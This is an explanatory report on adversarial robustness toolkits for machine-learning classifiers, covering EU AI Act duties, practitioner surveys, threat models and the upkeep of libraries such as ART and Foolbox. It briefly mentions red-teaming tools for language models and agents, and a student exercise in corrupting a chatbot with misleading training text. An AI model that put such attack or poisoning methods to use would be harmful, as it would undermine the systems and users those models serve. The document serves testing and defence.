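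**The rAI-toolbox**, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, addresses a programming problem: standard training software is designed to adjust a model's weights, not its inputs. Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, let developers write training and attacks as the same kind of PyTorch loop. For an attack, the optimiser adjusts the settings of a perturbation instead of the model's weights:

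maximise over δ in Δ: L(f(g(x, δ)), y)

Here g is an adjustable change to the input x, δ stands for its settings and Δ for their permitted range. As before, f is the model, y the correct label and L the loss. If g adds a separate amount to each pixel, the loop performs the same search as PGD. If g blurs the image and δ sets the length and direction of the blur, the loop searches for the worst blur in the permitted range. The lid team could use this to check whether its three fixed levels of blur missed a more damaging one.

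Soklaski and colleagues chose to support only PyTorch because they found that libraries for several frameworks were hard to scale and combine with other software. The rewritten Foolbox runs directly in three frameworks, which suggests that this is not always true. Soklaski's group also built a companion library, hydra-zen, which helps save each run's full configuration in a readable file. This makes a test much easier to repeat, though different hardware or package versions can still change the result. Their paper demonstrates the tools on published image models and does not name outside users.

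### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. The lid classifier would probably fall into neither category, because it only checks quality.

High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples, tampered training data or tampered pre-trained components,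 as well as attacks on confidentiality.

Many of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre still gives that date in its guide to the standards. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

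### The state of the standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes the harmonised standards that a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is preparing for the AI Act.

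Most of the standards in this set are unfinished. The table combines CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) draft with three entries from the iTeh Standards catalogue: *prEN 18282*, *prEN 18229-1* and *Artificial intelligence*. At the enquiry stage, national standards bodies comment on a draft.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Formal vote closed in June 2026 |
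| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began in May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |

Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286 as published, but iTeh Standards marks it as not harmonised, so it does not yet create a legal presumption of conformity.

It is unclear where robustness fits in this set. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, from the German standards institute, titles prEN 18229-2 "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page calls the same part "Transparency" and lists accuracy as a separate Part 4. The committee seems to have split up an earlier draft. DIN opened its project for Part 4 only on 4 August 2026, which leaves companies little time to apply the result before December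 2027.

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Verifiers are formal methods, while attacks and corruption tests provide other kinds of evidence. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. A team can use it to describe what a verifier checked and over which inputs, but has to choose those inputs itself.

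### Can a tool's output meet the requirements?

Neither Article 15 nor these two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 specify a perturbation set, budget or pass mark for all models. One number could hardly suit both a credit-scoring table and a medical image, but without a common requirement, a company can choose an easy test. Suppose a model keeps 82% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 1/255 and 30% at 4/255. Reporting only the first figure would make the model look much more robust than reporting both would.

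Other parts of the AI Act narrow this freedom a little. Article 9 requires the company to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The lid team's table of limits would meet this requirement, but a limit chosen after seeing the results would not. The technical documentation must include the robustness metrics and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. For most of the listed uses, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an outside expert may never question its perturbation budget.

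Toolkits can supply part of the evidence for each duty in Article 15:

| Duty | What a toolkit can provide | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate and consistent level of robustness | Accuracy under stated changes, for every version | A reason why that level is appropriate |
| Resilience to errors and faults | Results of corruption tests | Tests of cameras, networks and backup plans |
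| Measures against adversarial examples | Attack results, proofs, a hardened model | A realistic threat model and a plan for responding to attacks |
| Measures against tampered data and confidentiality attacks | Some tests, in broad libraries such as ART | Control over suppliers, data and access |

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, may eventually give firmer answers. According to its abstract, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves its goal. The abstract gives no numbers, and the criteria could concern a company's procedures rather than a model's accuracy under attack.

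US guidance also leaves the thresholds to the user. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asks defence teams whether their metrics suit the task and the conditions of use, and how they document results. NIST's *Measure* page, part of a voluntary risk framework now under revision, asks organisations to start with the most significant risks and to document those they will not or cannot measure. For the lid team, that means recording untested risks as carefully as its scores.

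## Do practitioners use these tools, and what stops them?

Most practitioners in the studies published since 2020 did not protect their models against deliberate attacks, and few knew much about such attacks. In the most detailed interviews, nobody knew of a ready-made tool for defending a model. It is harder to say how common robustness toolkits are across the industry, because the samples were small or consisted of volunteers, and most questions were about security in general. There is also much less evidence about testing for noise, weather or typing errors than about attacks.

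### What the studies found

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

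The best-known figure from this study, given in the paper's introduction, is that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. The detailed findings give 22 out of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question properly. The introduction seems to count those three as lacking tools. The second figure is therefore better, though the share, 88%, is almost the same. Most of the organisations worked in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and banking, so ordinary companies were probably no better prepared.

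Boenisch and colleagues (2021) found that practitioners' awareness of security and privacy was low overall. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study had 83 participants, while *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports 72. According to the 2022 paper, people who developed models scored higher than people who only applied them.

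In a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 29% of 139 anonymous practitioners said they knew about adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. The share across the industry may be lower, because the researchers recruited partly from an online community for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Participants who knew about the subject worried more about attacks and had more protective measures in place. However, these measures included documentation and incident response plans, so having more of them does not mean that a team used a robustness toolkit. Worry could also have led people to learn about the subject.

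In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues avoided some of this bias by not mentioning security when they recruited. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork and interviewed them for an average of 80 minutes each. Nearly half had not heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, only one had tested a model for such weaknesses before release, and none monitored a model for attacks. Many said they would look for an existing package if they needed a defence, but none knew of or used one, although CleverHans, Foolbox and ART had all been public for years.

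The survey by Kakkad and colleagues appeared in 2026, but the researchers recruited some of its 12 professionals at a conference in 2023. Concern about attacks was associated with education or work experience in security, but not with a background in machine learning. With so few people, the lack of an association with machine learning means little. The p-value for work experience in machine learning was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a few more participants could have changed the result. The academic half of the paper covers 15 students who tried two hacking exercises and answered different questions, so industry and academia can't be compared directly.

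These results may not apply to teams that build on language models. In another survey, from 2023, Grosse's group excluded people who worked only with systems such as ChatGPT, and most of Mink's interviewees made forecasts or classified data. A team that calls a language model over the internet may never train a model, so it could face quite different obstacles.

### Obstacles inside companies

Practitioners have **low awareness** of attacks on models partly because they rarely have to learn about them. Mink and colleagues found that practitioners mostly study what a project, employer or degree requires, which almost never includes these attacks. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across attacks on models at university, but none could describe a concrete defence. Participants who tried to learn from research papers found them hard to follow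 and harder to apply.

Short practical exercises might help. In Kakkad and colleagues' student study, participants had to corrupt a shopping chatbot by feeding it misleading text. Afterwards, more of them than before disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. But all 15 were volunteers who already liked security or hacking contests, and the exercises concerned tampered training data, not robustness to changed inputs.

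**Unclear responsibility** lets each group assume that another has done the work. Some of Mink's interviewees assigned the job to security staff, others to web developers or the company's owner. Only one worked somewhere with a team dedicated to attacks on models. Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts believed the algorithms in TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch were already hardened against attack, and that organisations renting machine learning as a cloud service expected the provider to handle this protection. The analysts were mistaken, because PyTorch trains whatever model the developer specifies without hardening it.

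**Customers and managers rarely ask** for robustness tests. One of Mink's participants took security courses because large clients wanted the certificates, which suggests that practitioners respond when clients ask. But clients can't easily ask for tests they haven't heard of. Even in the defence sector, where attacks are a routine concern, one participant said their team had to explain the problem to clients and suppliers. The European duties that start in December 2027 may create some demand in high-risk fields.

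**Time and money** are short too. One interviewee said that project schedules were so short that nobody had the energy to develop defences. Another estimated that proper protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

**Losing accuracy** is a worry for people who might otherwise accept a defence. An interviewee who worked on financial models said that a bank would not give up any accuracy because doing so would lose it money. Another thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse. In the 2026 survey, accuracy was the most common worry about adopting security measures. The paper reports the share as 68%, which is impossible with 12 people; the true count was probably eight. The worry is justified for adversarial training, but it can't explain why teams don't test, since running an attack or a corruption test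 leaves the model unchanged.

**The tools often don't suit the data practitioners use.** Only two of Mink's 21 participants listed images among the data they used. Most worked with sales figures, customer records, text or other business data. Tocchetti and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers on robustness and found far more work on computer vision than on everything else. A developer working with a table of loan applications will therefore find that a typical attack library has many methods for changing pixels but few that produce a valid application.

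Some of Mink's participants already tested robustness informally. One asked colleagues to try any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke the model. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or complicated sentences. Such tests can expose crude failures but will usually miss the small, carefully chosen changes that an attack library finds. Their use suggests that these teams would accept a test that took little effort to run.

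### Which obstacles could software remove?

Several participants wanted defences built into the libraries and cloud platforms they already used. One expected a mention in TensorFlow to make far more people aware of the problem. But TensorFlow's security guidance already linked to tools for testing models against attacks when Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020, and three years later Mink's interviewees still knew of no such tools. A test that runs by default would reach more developers than a link they have to find.

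| Obstacle | What software could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low awareness | Run a basic test whenever a model is trained | Learn what a failure means for their product |
| Tools that assume expert knowledge | Choose attacks, check for masked gradients and explain the result | Design attacks on unusual defences |
| Tools made for images | Supply realistic edits for tables, text and other data | State which edits are possible in their field |
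| Lack of time | Repeat the tests automatically | Investigate and repair failures |
| Lost accuracy | Reduce the loss through better training methods | Decide how much loss is acceptable |
| Wrong threat model | Ask who can query the system and how often | Find out how the system is really deployed |
| Unclear responsibility | Send each failed test to a named person | Name that person and give them time |
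| No demand | Produce a report that a client can read | Ask for the report and act on it |

Software can help most with the first four obstacles, but automatic tests can mislead developers who know nothing about attacks. These developers will not notice when the default perturbation budget is too small or the attack stopped too early. Passing such a weak test could make them more confident without making their model any safer. Built-in tests should therefore report what they did not cover and use the checks for failed attacks described earlier.

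Responsibility for security, and demand for it, depend on the company and its customers. Mink and colleagues recommend building a culture of security within machine learning teams, partly by appointing advocates for it. They found that data engineers, model builders and security staff often worked separately, a problem this culture would also address. Several participants did not know how other teams collected or checked the data, so nobody could draw up a threat model for the whole system.

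### Do research threat models match deployed systems?

Researchers often assume that an attacker has a copy of the model. To find out how realistic this is, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Each practitioner described one project and said whether outsiders could access its training data, model, inputs and outputs.

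Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack in 4.1% of cases, or 34.6% if the attack did not require access to the model itself. A quarter of the participants reported that outsiders had access to none of the four components.

Survey respondents also reported how many queries an outsider could make. The table compares their answers with the smallest number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

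| Queries an outsider can make | Share of participants | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, and that most black-box attacks are designed for a range of queries that is rare in practice. The first point is well supported, but the second makes the attacks look less useful than they are, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could run against about 24% of the systems, which is the total for the last three groups that gave a limit. Square Attack, with the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack permits, could run against between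 17% and 24%. Getting it below 100 queries would still help, because it could then run against some of the systems in the second row.

The survey counted only outsiders' access, so its figures are too low for a company that has to worry about employees or clients. An attacker without access to the model may also be able to use a similar one as a substitute. Of the participants, 48.1% took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as the substitute. Attacking a substitute would also be the natural approach against the 7.4% of systems that accept outsiders' inputs but do not show them the results.

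White-box tests show the worst case but are a poor estimate of what a typical outsider can do today. A company deciding how much to spend needs to know both, and a toolkit could help by reporting robust accuracy at the number of queries the deployed system allows, next to the white-box result.

### Is it reasonable not to use them?

Many companies may well be right to put their effort elsewhere, because their attackers have easier methods than using a model's gradients. A security analyst told Kumar and colleagues that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Ten of the 28 organisations said tampering with training data was the attack on machine learning that would hurt them most, and only two chose adversarial examples.

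In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 participants said that someone or something had got around their AI system. Only five described an attack on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. The others reported data breaches, hijacked computers and similar problems, or gave too little detail. These five attacks apparently needed no sophisticated mathematics. In one, job applicants filled their applications with spam to do better in an automated selection. In another, workers who felt threatened by automation sabotaged the labels they were supposed to supply.

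Participants who considered evasion irrelevant often had sensible reasons. Eleven said that an attacker could not reach the inputs, ten that the attack made no sense for their use, and seven that nobody would gain enough from it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that research has focused on machine learning defences and neglected two other responses. A company can change the system around the model, or its managers can accept the risk.

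A defence can cost more than it saves. Suppose a company expects a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so a defence that stops half of such attacks is worth $5,000 a year. That would pay for very little of a specialist's time, and the defence might also lower the model's accuracy.

This calculation depends heavily on the 2% estimate. If the true chance is 20%, the same defence is worth $50,000 a year. Practitioners often have a poor basis for such an estimate. One of Mink's participants offered a model through a public interface, which was enough for a black-box attack, but believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's servers to create adversarial examples. In the 2022 survey, five people dismissed evasion with arguments about training data, which an evasion attack does not alter.

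The small number of known incidents is also weak evidence of safety. None of Mink's interviewees monitored their models for attacks, and someone whose altered input gets past a filter has no reason to report it. Mink and colleagues cite a serious case in which attackers evaded the face recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers.

The case for low use also leaves out ordinary changes to inputs, such as a dirty camera lens or customers' misspellings, which can cause errors even at a company with nothing worth attacking. Two of the three evasion reports in the 2022 survey concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images and planned dangerous paths, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose.

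On this evidence, many teams can reasonably do without adversarial training, and some without gradient attacks. They have much less excuse for not first working out who can reach the model, what those people could gain and which ordinary changes it will encounter. That takes an afternoon for a simple system and requires no toolkit.

### Bringing practitioners into the research

Tocchetti and colleagues noticed the same gap in their 2022 survey of 380 research papers, where they called practitioners conspicuously absent. Many methods implicitly depend on people, for example to decide which altered sentences still sound natural or which kinds of weather matter, but few papers examine how well people can do this. Tocchetti and colleagues also wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied the gap between research and practice for robustness, but Kumar's interviews and Boenisch's study had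 already covered the security side. Their claim was closer to the truth for noise, weather and other natural changes, which Kumar's team had deliberately left out.

Their main proposal is a robustness question bank, modelled on one that Liao and colleagues made for explainability (methods for showing why a model gave an answer). Researchers would interview practitioners about their own projects or an invented scenario, and collect the questions they ask while building a model. A developer might ask how dark a photograph can get before the model fails, or which of two models handles spelling mistakes better. Sorting the questions by whether an existing tool can answer them would help tool makers see what is missing. Tocchetti's team also expected the interviews to show that people need help choosing among the many robustness measures, as studies of fairness tools had found for fairness measures.

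The second proposal is to fit robustness into the tools and routines developers already have. This includes interfaces for finding failures, checklists, shared records of the changes that matter in a given field, and a "trust contract" that states which data and tasks a model is meant for. Nobody had yet found a suitable way to write such a contract formally.

Later work has answered part of this. Mink's interviews are the kind of study the survey recommended, and they explain in far more detail than earlier work why defences are missing. The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues added figures on how companies deploy their models. But both studies are about attacks, and neither produced a question bank. On the software side, Kitware's guide matching camera problems to simulated changes is close to the field-specific lists Tocchetti's team imagined. Microsoft's RAMPART puts attacks on agents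 into an ordinary Python test program.

Only a trial with users can show whether people can use a tool well, even when it fits into a familiar program. CheckList, the testing tool for language models, had such a trial in 2020. In the surveys and interviews described here, people reported what they did and knew, but nobody watched them work with a toolkit. A useful trial of an attack library would give developers a model with masked gradients and count how many notice that its high robustness score is wrong.

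## Are the tools maintained, and what do they leave uncovered?

Many open-source robustness libraries are no longer regularly developed. On 21 January 2026, only five of the 28 tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied had received new code in the previous 180 days. Most of the 28 focus on evasion attacks, and few address tampered training data or support models that work on graphs. Verifiers and scanners for language models seem to be better maintained, but the study does not include them.

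### How the study chose and classified the tools

Owotogbe and colleagues started with 11 tools that Agarwal and Nene had compared in 2025, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. They drew 43 search terms, such as "adversarial robustness" and "import art", from the tools' documentation and code. They searched GitHub twice for each term, once among projects and once within code, and kept at most ten results from each search. This gave 334 new candidates.

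Each new tool had to be public, reusable and documented, with a recognised open-source licence. Of 334 candidates, 317 were rejected, including course assignments, duplicates and scripts that only reproduce one paper's results. The remaining 17 brought the total to 28 tools.

The study counts a project as active if its main branch received at least one commit (a saved change to the project's code) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026, and as archived if its owner has made it read-only. All other projects count as inactive.

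| Status | Number | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 5 | ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, LLMart (Intel's toolkit for attacking language models), ASTRA-RL (a stress-testing project from 2025) |
| Inactive | 22 | CleverHans, Foolbox, TextAttack, Torchattacks, AutoAttack and 17 others |
| Archived | 1 | PromptBench |

The number of tools counted as active depends partly on the 180-day cutoff. Six of the inactive tools, including TextAttack, had a commit in 2025, so a one-year cutoff could have raised the number of active tools to as many as 11. Another 12 had their last commit in 2023 or earlier, and a longer cutoff would hardly change their status.

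### How long do projects stay active?

Owotogbe and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each project only for as long as its history is known. A simple average of project lifetimes would be misleading because the five active projects have not ended yet. To see how the method works, suppose one of ten projects stops in its first year, so 90% survive. Another is still active but only a year old, so it leaves the count. If two of the remaining eight stop in their second year, 75% of those eight survive, and the estimated two-year survival rate is 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5%.

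For the 27 unarchived projects, the median time from first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months (about 3.4 years). An estimated 92.44% were still active after one year and 30.42% after five. If a new tool is built into a product with a five-year life, its development will therefore probably stop before the product is retired.

The paper gives a second set of results, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% of projects still active after five years. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days. The lower figures probably treat a project's last commit as its end, while the higher ones add the 180 days of inactivity, as the paper's stated method requires. Few projects are old enough to support estimates beyond five years.

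### Why popularity misleads

GitHub users can star a project, much like bookmarking it. CleverHans has 6,402 stars, more than any other tool in the study, but its last commit was in 2023. It still gained 221 stars in 2025, while the active tools SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, LLMart and ASTRA-RL gained 171 combined.

Neither a library's popularity nor how quickly its team closes problem reports is a reliable guide to choosing one. Developers who install the most popular library, CleverHans, get version 4.0.0, in which Pintor and colleagues found that PGD can discard a successful attack. CleverHans took an average of 80 days to close a report, and ART took 173.

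### ART, Foolbox and TextAttack since January

| Tool | Status in January 2026 | Latest known release |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Active | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| Foolbox | Inactive | 3.3.4, March 2024 |
| TextAttack | Inactive | 0.3.11, August 2026 |

**TextAttack** has resumed releases after a gap of more than two years. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dates the signature on version 0.3.11 to 14 August 2026. The survival estimate counts inactive projects as ended, but this release shows that inactivity can be temporary. TextAttack's developers still label it "alpha". According to QData's *Releases* page, they disabled tests before version 0.3.10 because of problems with computing resources, so users may want to check whether those tests run again.

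**ART**, IBM Research's toolbox, has become less active. In June 2026, OpenTrain, a site that tracks code for research papers, listed the last upload to ART's repository as 12 December 2025, 180 days earlier. Without another commit within a day, ART would have become inactive under the rule that classed it as active in January. People still use it, though. It had 27,716 downloads in 30 days, including automated installations. More than a third of downloads over the previous quarter were of older versions, so many users may lack later fixes.

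**Foolbox** has had no release since 4 March 2024, according to PyPI. Rauber and colleagues say they test it with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, both several years old. Foolbox still had 13,827 downloads in a month and 132 public projects that depend on it, according to the *JOSS* page on ecosyste.ms.

Inactive code may still work well. The PGD algorithm has not changed since 2017, and AutoAttack is useful as a benchmark partly because its four attacks stay the same. Owotogbe and colleagues accept this, and call a project "abandoned" only if its maintainers have explicitly said so or its repository is archived. The greater risk is that a tool stops working with a new version of PyTorch, or that nobody fixes an error.

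Some of those errors are security flaws. *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one that affects ART up to version 1.20.1. ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine learning pipelines, loads model files in a way that also runs any code hidden in them, so an attacker who can replace the model file can run code on the computer that performs the test. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists two more flaws in the same component and rates all three 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

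The database published its entry on 12 May 2026. A month later, ART's latest release was still 1.20.1, so users had no fixed version to install. Developers who call ART's attacks from their own scripts don't normally use the Kubeflow component, but they should still be careful with model files from strangers.

### What the tools cover

The study assigns each tool to one type of model:

| Type of model | Tools |
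|---|---|
| Deep learning in general | 13 |
| Traditional machine learning | 5 |
| Language processing | 4 |
| Large language models | 3 |
| Federated learning | 1 (ByzFL) |
| Graph learning | 1 (Graph Robustness Benchmark) |
| Vision-language models | 1 (RobustVLM) |

In federated learning, several devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, so one dishonest participant can corrupt the result. Graph models work on networks, such as payments between accounts, and an attacker may add or remove a connection. Vision-language models take both pictures and text. All three specialised tools were inactive in January. The table slightly understates coverage because it lists DeepRobust, which attacks both images and graphs, under only one type, but that tool was inactive too.

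The tools in the study mainly support evasion attacks, while poisoning, backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) and model extraction make up most of the rest. Evasion is easier to package as a library because it needs only a finished model and some test inputs, whereas testing for poisoning usually requires retraining the model. But the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed worried more about poisoning than about evasion.

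Commercial products may fill some of the gap. Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML red teaming suite* (2026) announced more than 20 attacks on image, text and tabular classifiers, including extraction and attacks that reveal whether a record was in the training data. This is the vendor's description, and outsiders can't inspect a closed product's attacks as easily as open-source code.

Fewer than half of the tools offer any defence. The study's main table lists 116 defences across 13 tools, and 37 of these are in ART. The other four active tools have none, so more than two thirds of the listed defences are in software that was inactive in January.

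Training methods account for 41.1% of the defences and input preprocessing for 33.0%. The remaining quarter consists of detectors, filters on the model's output and changes to the model itself. The large share of preprocessing is a poor sign, because preprocessing has often failed against attacks designed for the specific defence. The count omits some features that help harden models. For example, it includes no defences from TextAttack, which has commands for training models and for adding altered text to training data.

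### What the study leaves out

The sample contains no neural-network verifier, no package for simulating fog or blur in images, and neither garak nor PyRIT. The search terms probably explain much of this. Owotogbe and colleagues took them from 11 established tools, most of them attack libraries, and people who write verifiers or language-model scanners tend to use different terms. The search also covered only Python projects on GitHub and kept only the ten with the most stars, so it could easily miss a good new tool with few stars.

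These omissions make the field look less active than it is. PyRIT and Inspect both had new releases in September 2026, and 13 verifiers entered that year's competition. The finding that 22 of 28 tools were inactive is good evidence about libraries for attacking and defending classifiers, but not about the newer families of tools.

### Why maintenance is hard

Robustness tools depend on frameworks that keep changing. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page, that update to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) added support for recent versions of YOLO, a family of object detectors, and removed support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow. It also removed the attacks that existed only for those two frameworks. A year later, ART's documentation still listed MXNet as supported.

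Owotogbe and colleagues searched the projects' problem reports and proposed code changes for words linked to maintenance. They found 320 that mentioned an API, the set of commands through which programs use each other. These took an average of 54 days to close, which the paper presents as a sign of how demanding such work is. But half were closed within five days, so a small number of long cases raised the average.

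Maintainers also have to add new attacks and correct old ones. Without new attacks, a tool will rate some models as more robust than they are. Errors in old attacks can distort results just as much. According to Safety CLI, Foolbox 3.3.3 fixed attacks that were named after Adam, a common optimisation method, but did not use it. Anyone who reported results from these attacks in an earlier version had therefore run a different attack from the one they named. AttackBench found further programming errors in several libraries, which suggests that this was not an isolated case.

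Research projects often lose their developers when a grant ends or a student graduates. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest this as one reason for inactivity, but they did not collect data on funding. In their table, three of 20 academic projects and two of seven company projects were active, although their text counts 22 academic projects and five company projects. These numbers are too small to show that company backing keeps a project active, and Microsoft's Counterfit and PromptBench are counterexamples.

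### What foundation hosting has done for ART

IBM handed ART over to LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, which accepted it as an incubation project in June 2020 and promoted it to "graduated", the foundation's highest level, in February 2022. The Linux Foundation hosts a website for ART and public mailing lists for announcements, technical discussion and governance, so outsiders can follow decisions about the project. The project also has a host if IBM loses interest.

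IBM's team still leads ART's development, according to IBM Research. The involvement of the LF AI & Data foundation has not prevented a decline in activity. ART's developers closed 296 of the code changes proposed in 2021, 165 of those from 2023 and 60 of those from 2024. In February 2025, the foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox Home* page showed no contributor activity for almost three years, though most of the work takes place on GitHub. ART might have declined faster without the foundation, but no comparable project exists to test this. Graduated status is a sign of orderly governance, but developers need to check separately whether anyone is writing code.

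### Checks before depending on a tool

1. **Match the tool to the threat.** List the attacks needed, then confirm that the tool provides each one for the right kind of data and framework. A long list of attacks is no help if the needed one works only in TensorFlow.
2. **Install it beside the current model.** Use a clean environment with the same framework version as the model, and run the tool's own tests. If it works only with an old version of PyTorch, keep it in a separate container.
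3. **Look at commits and releases separately.** ART had commits for months after its last release, and those changes do not reach people who install the released package. Also check whether the project is archived and how many people contribute.
4. **Search for known errors.** Read the release notes and open problem reports for the particular attack, and look up the tool in a vulnerability database. Run model files from outside the team on an isolated machine.
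5. **Try a case with a known answer.** On the earlier model with the score 2a − b − 0.1, an L∞ attack from (0.5, 0.4) should succeed with a budget of 0.2 and fail with 0.15. A different result points to a wrong setting or a fault in the tool.
6. **Compare two libraries.** Run the same attack from both with identical settings on a few hundred inputs. If one finds many more failures, investigate before using either figure.
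7. **Plan for the end of support.** Save a copy of the code and name a replacement, or someone who could repair the tool. ART and Foolbox both have the MIT licence, which allows a team to maintain its own version. Repeat these checks before each major release of the model.
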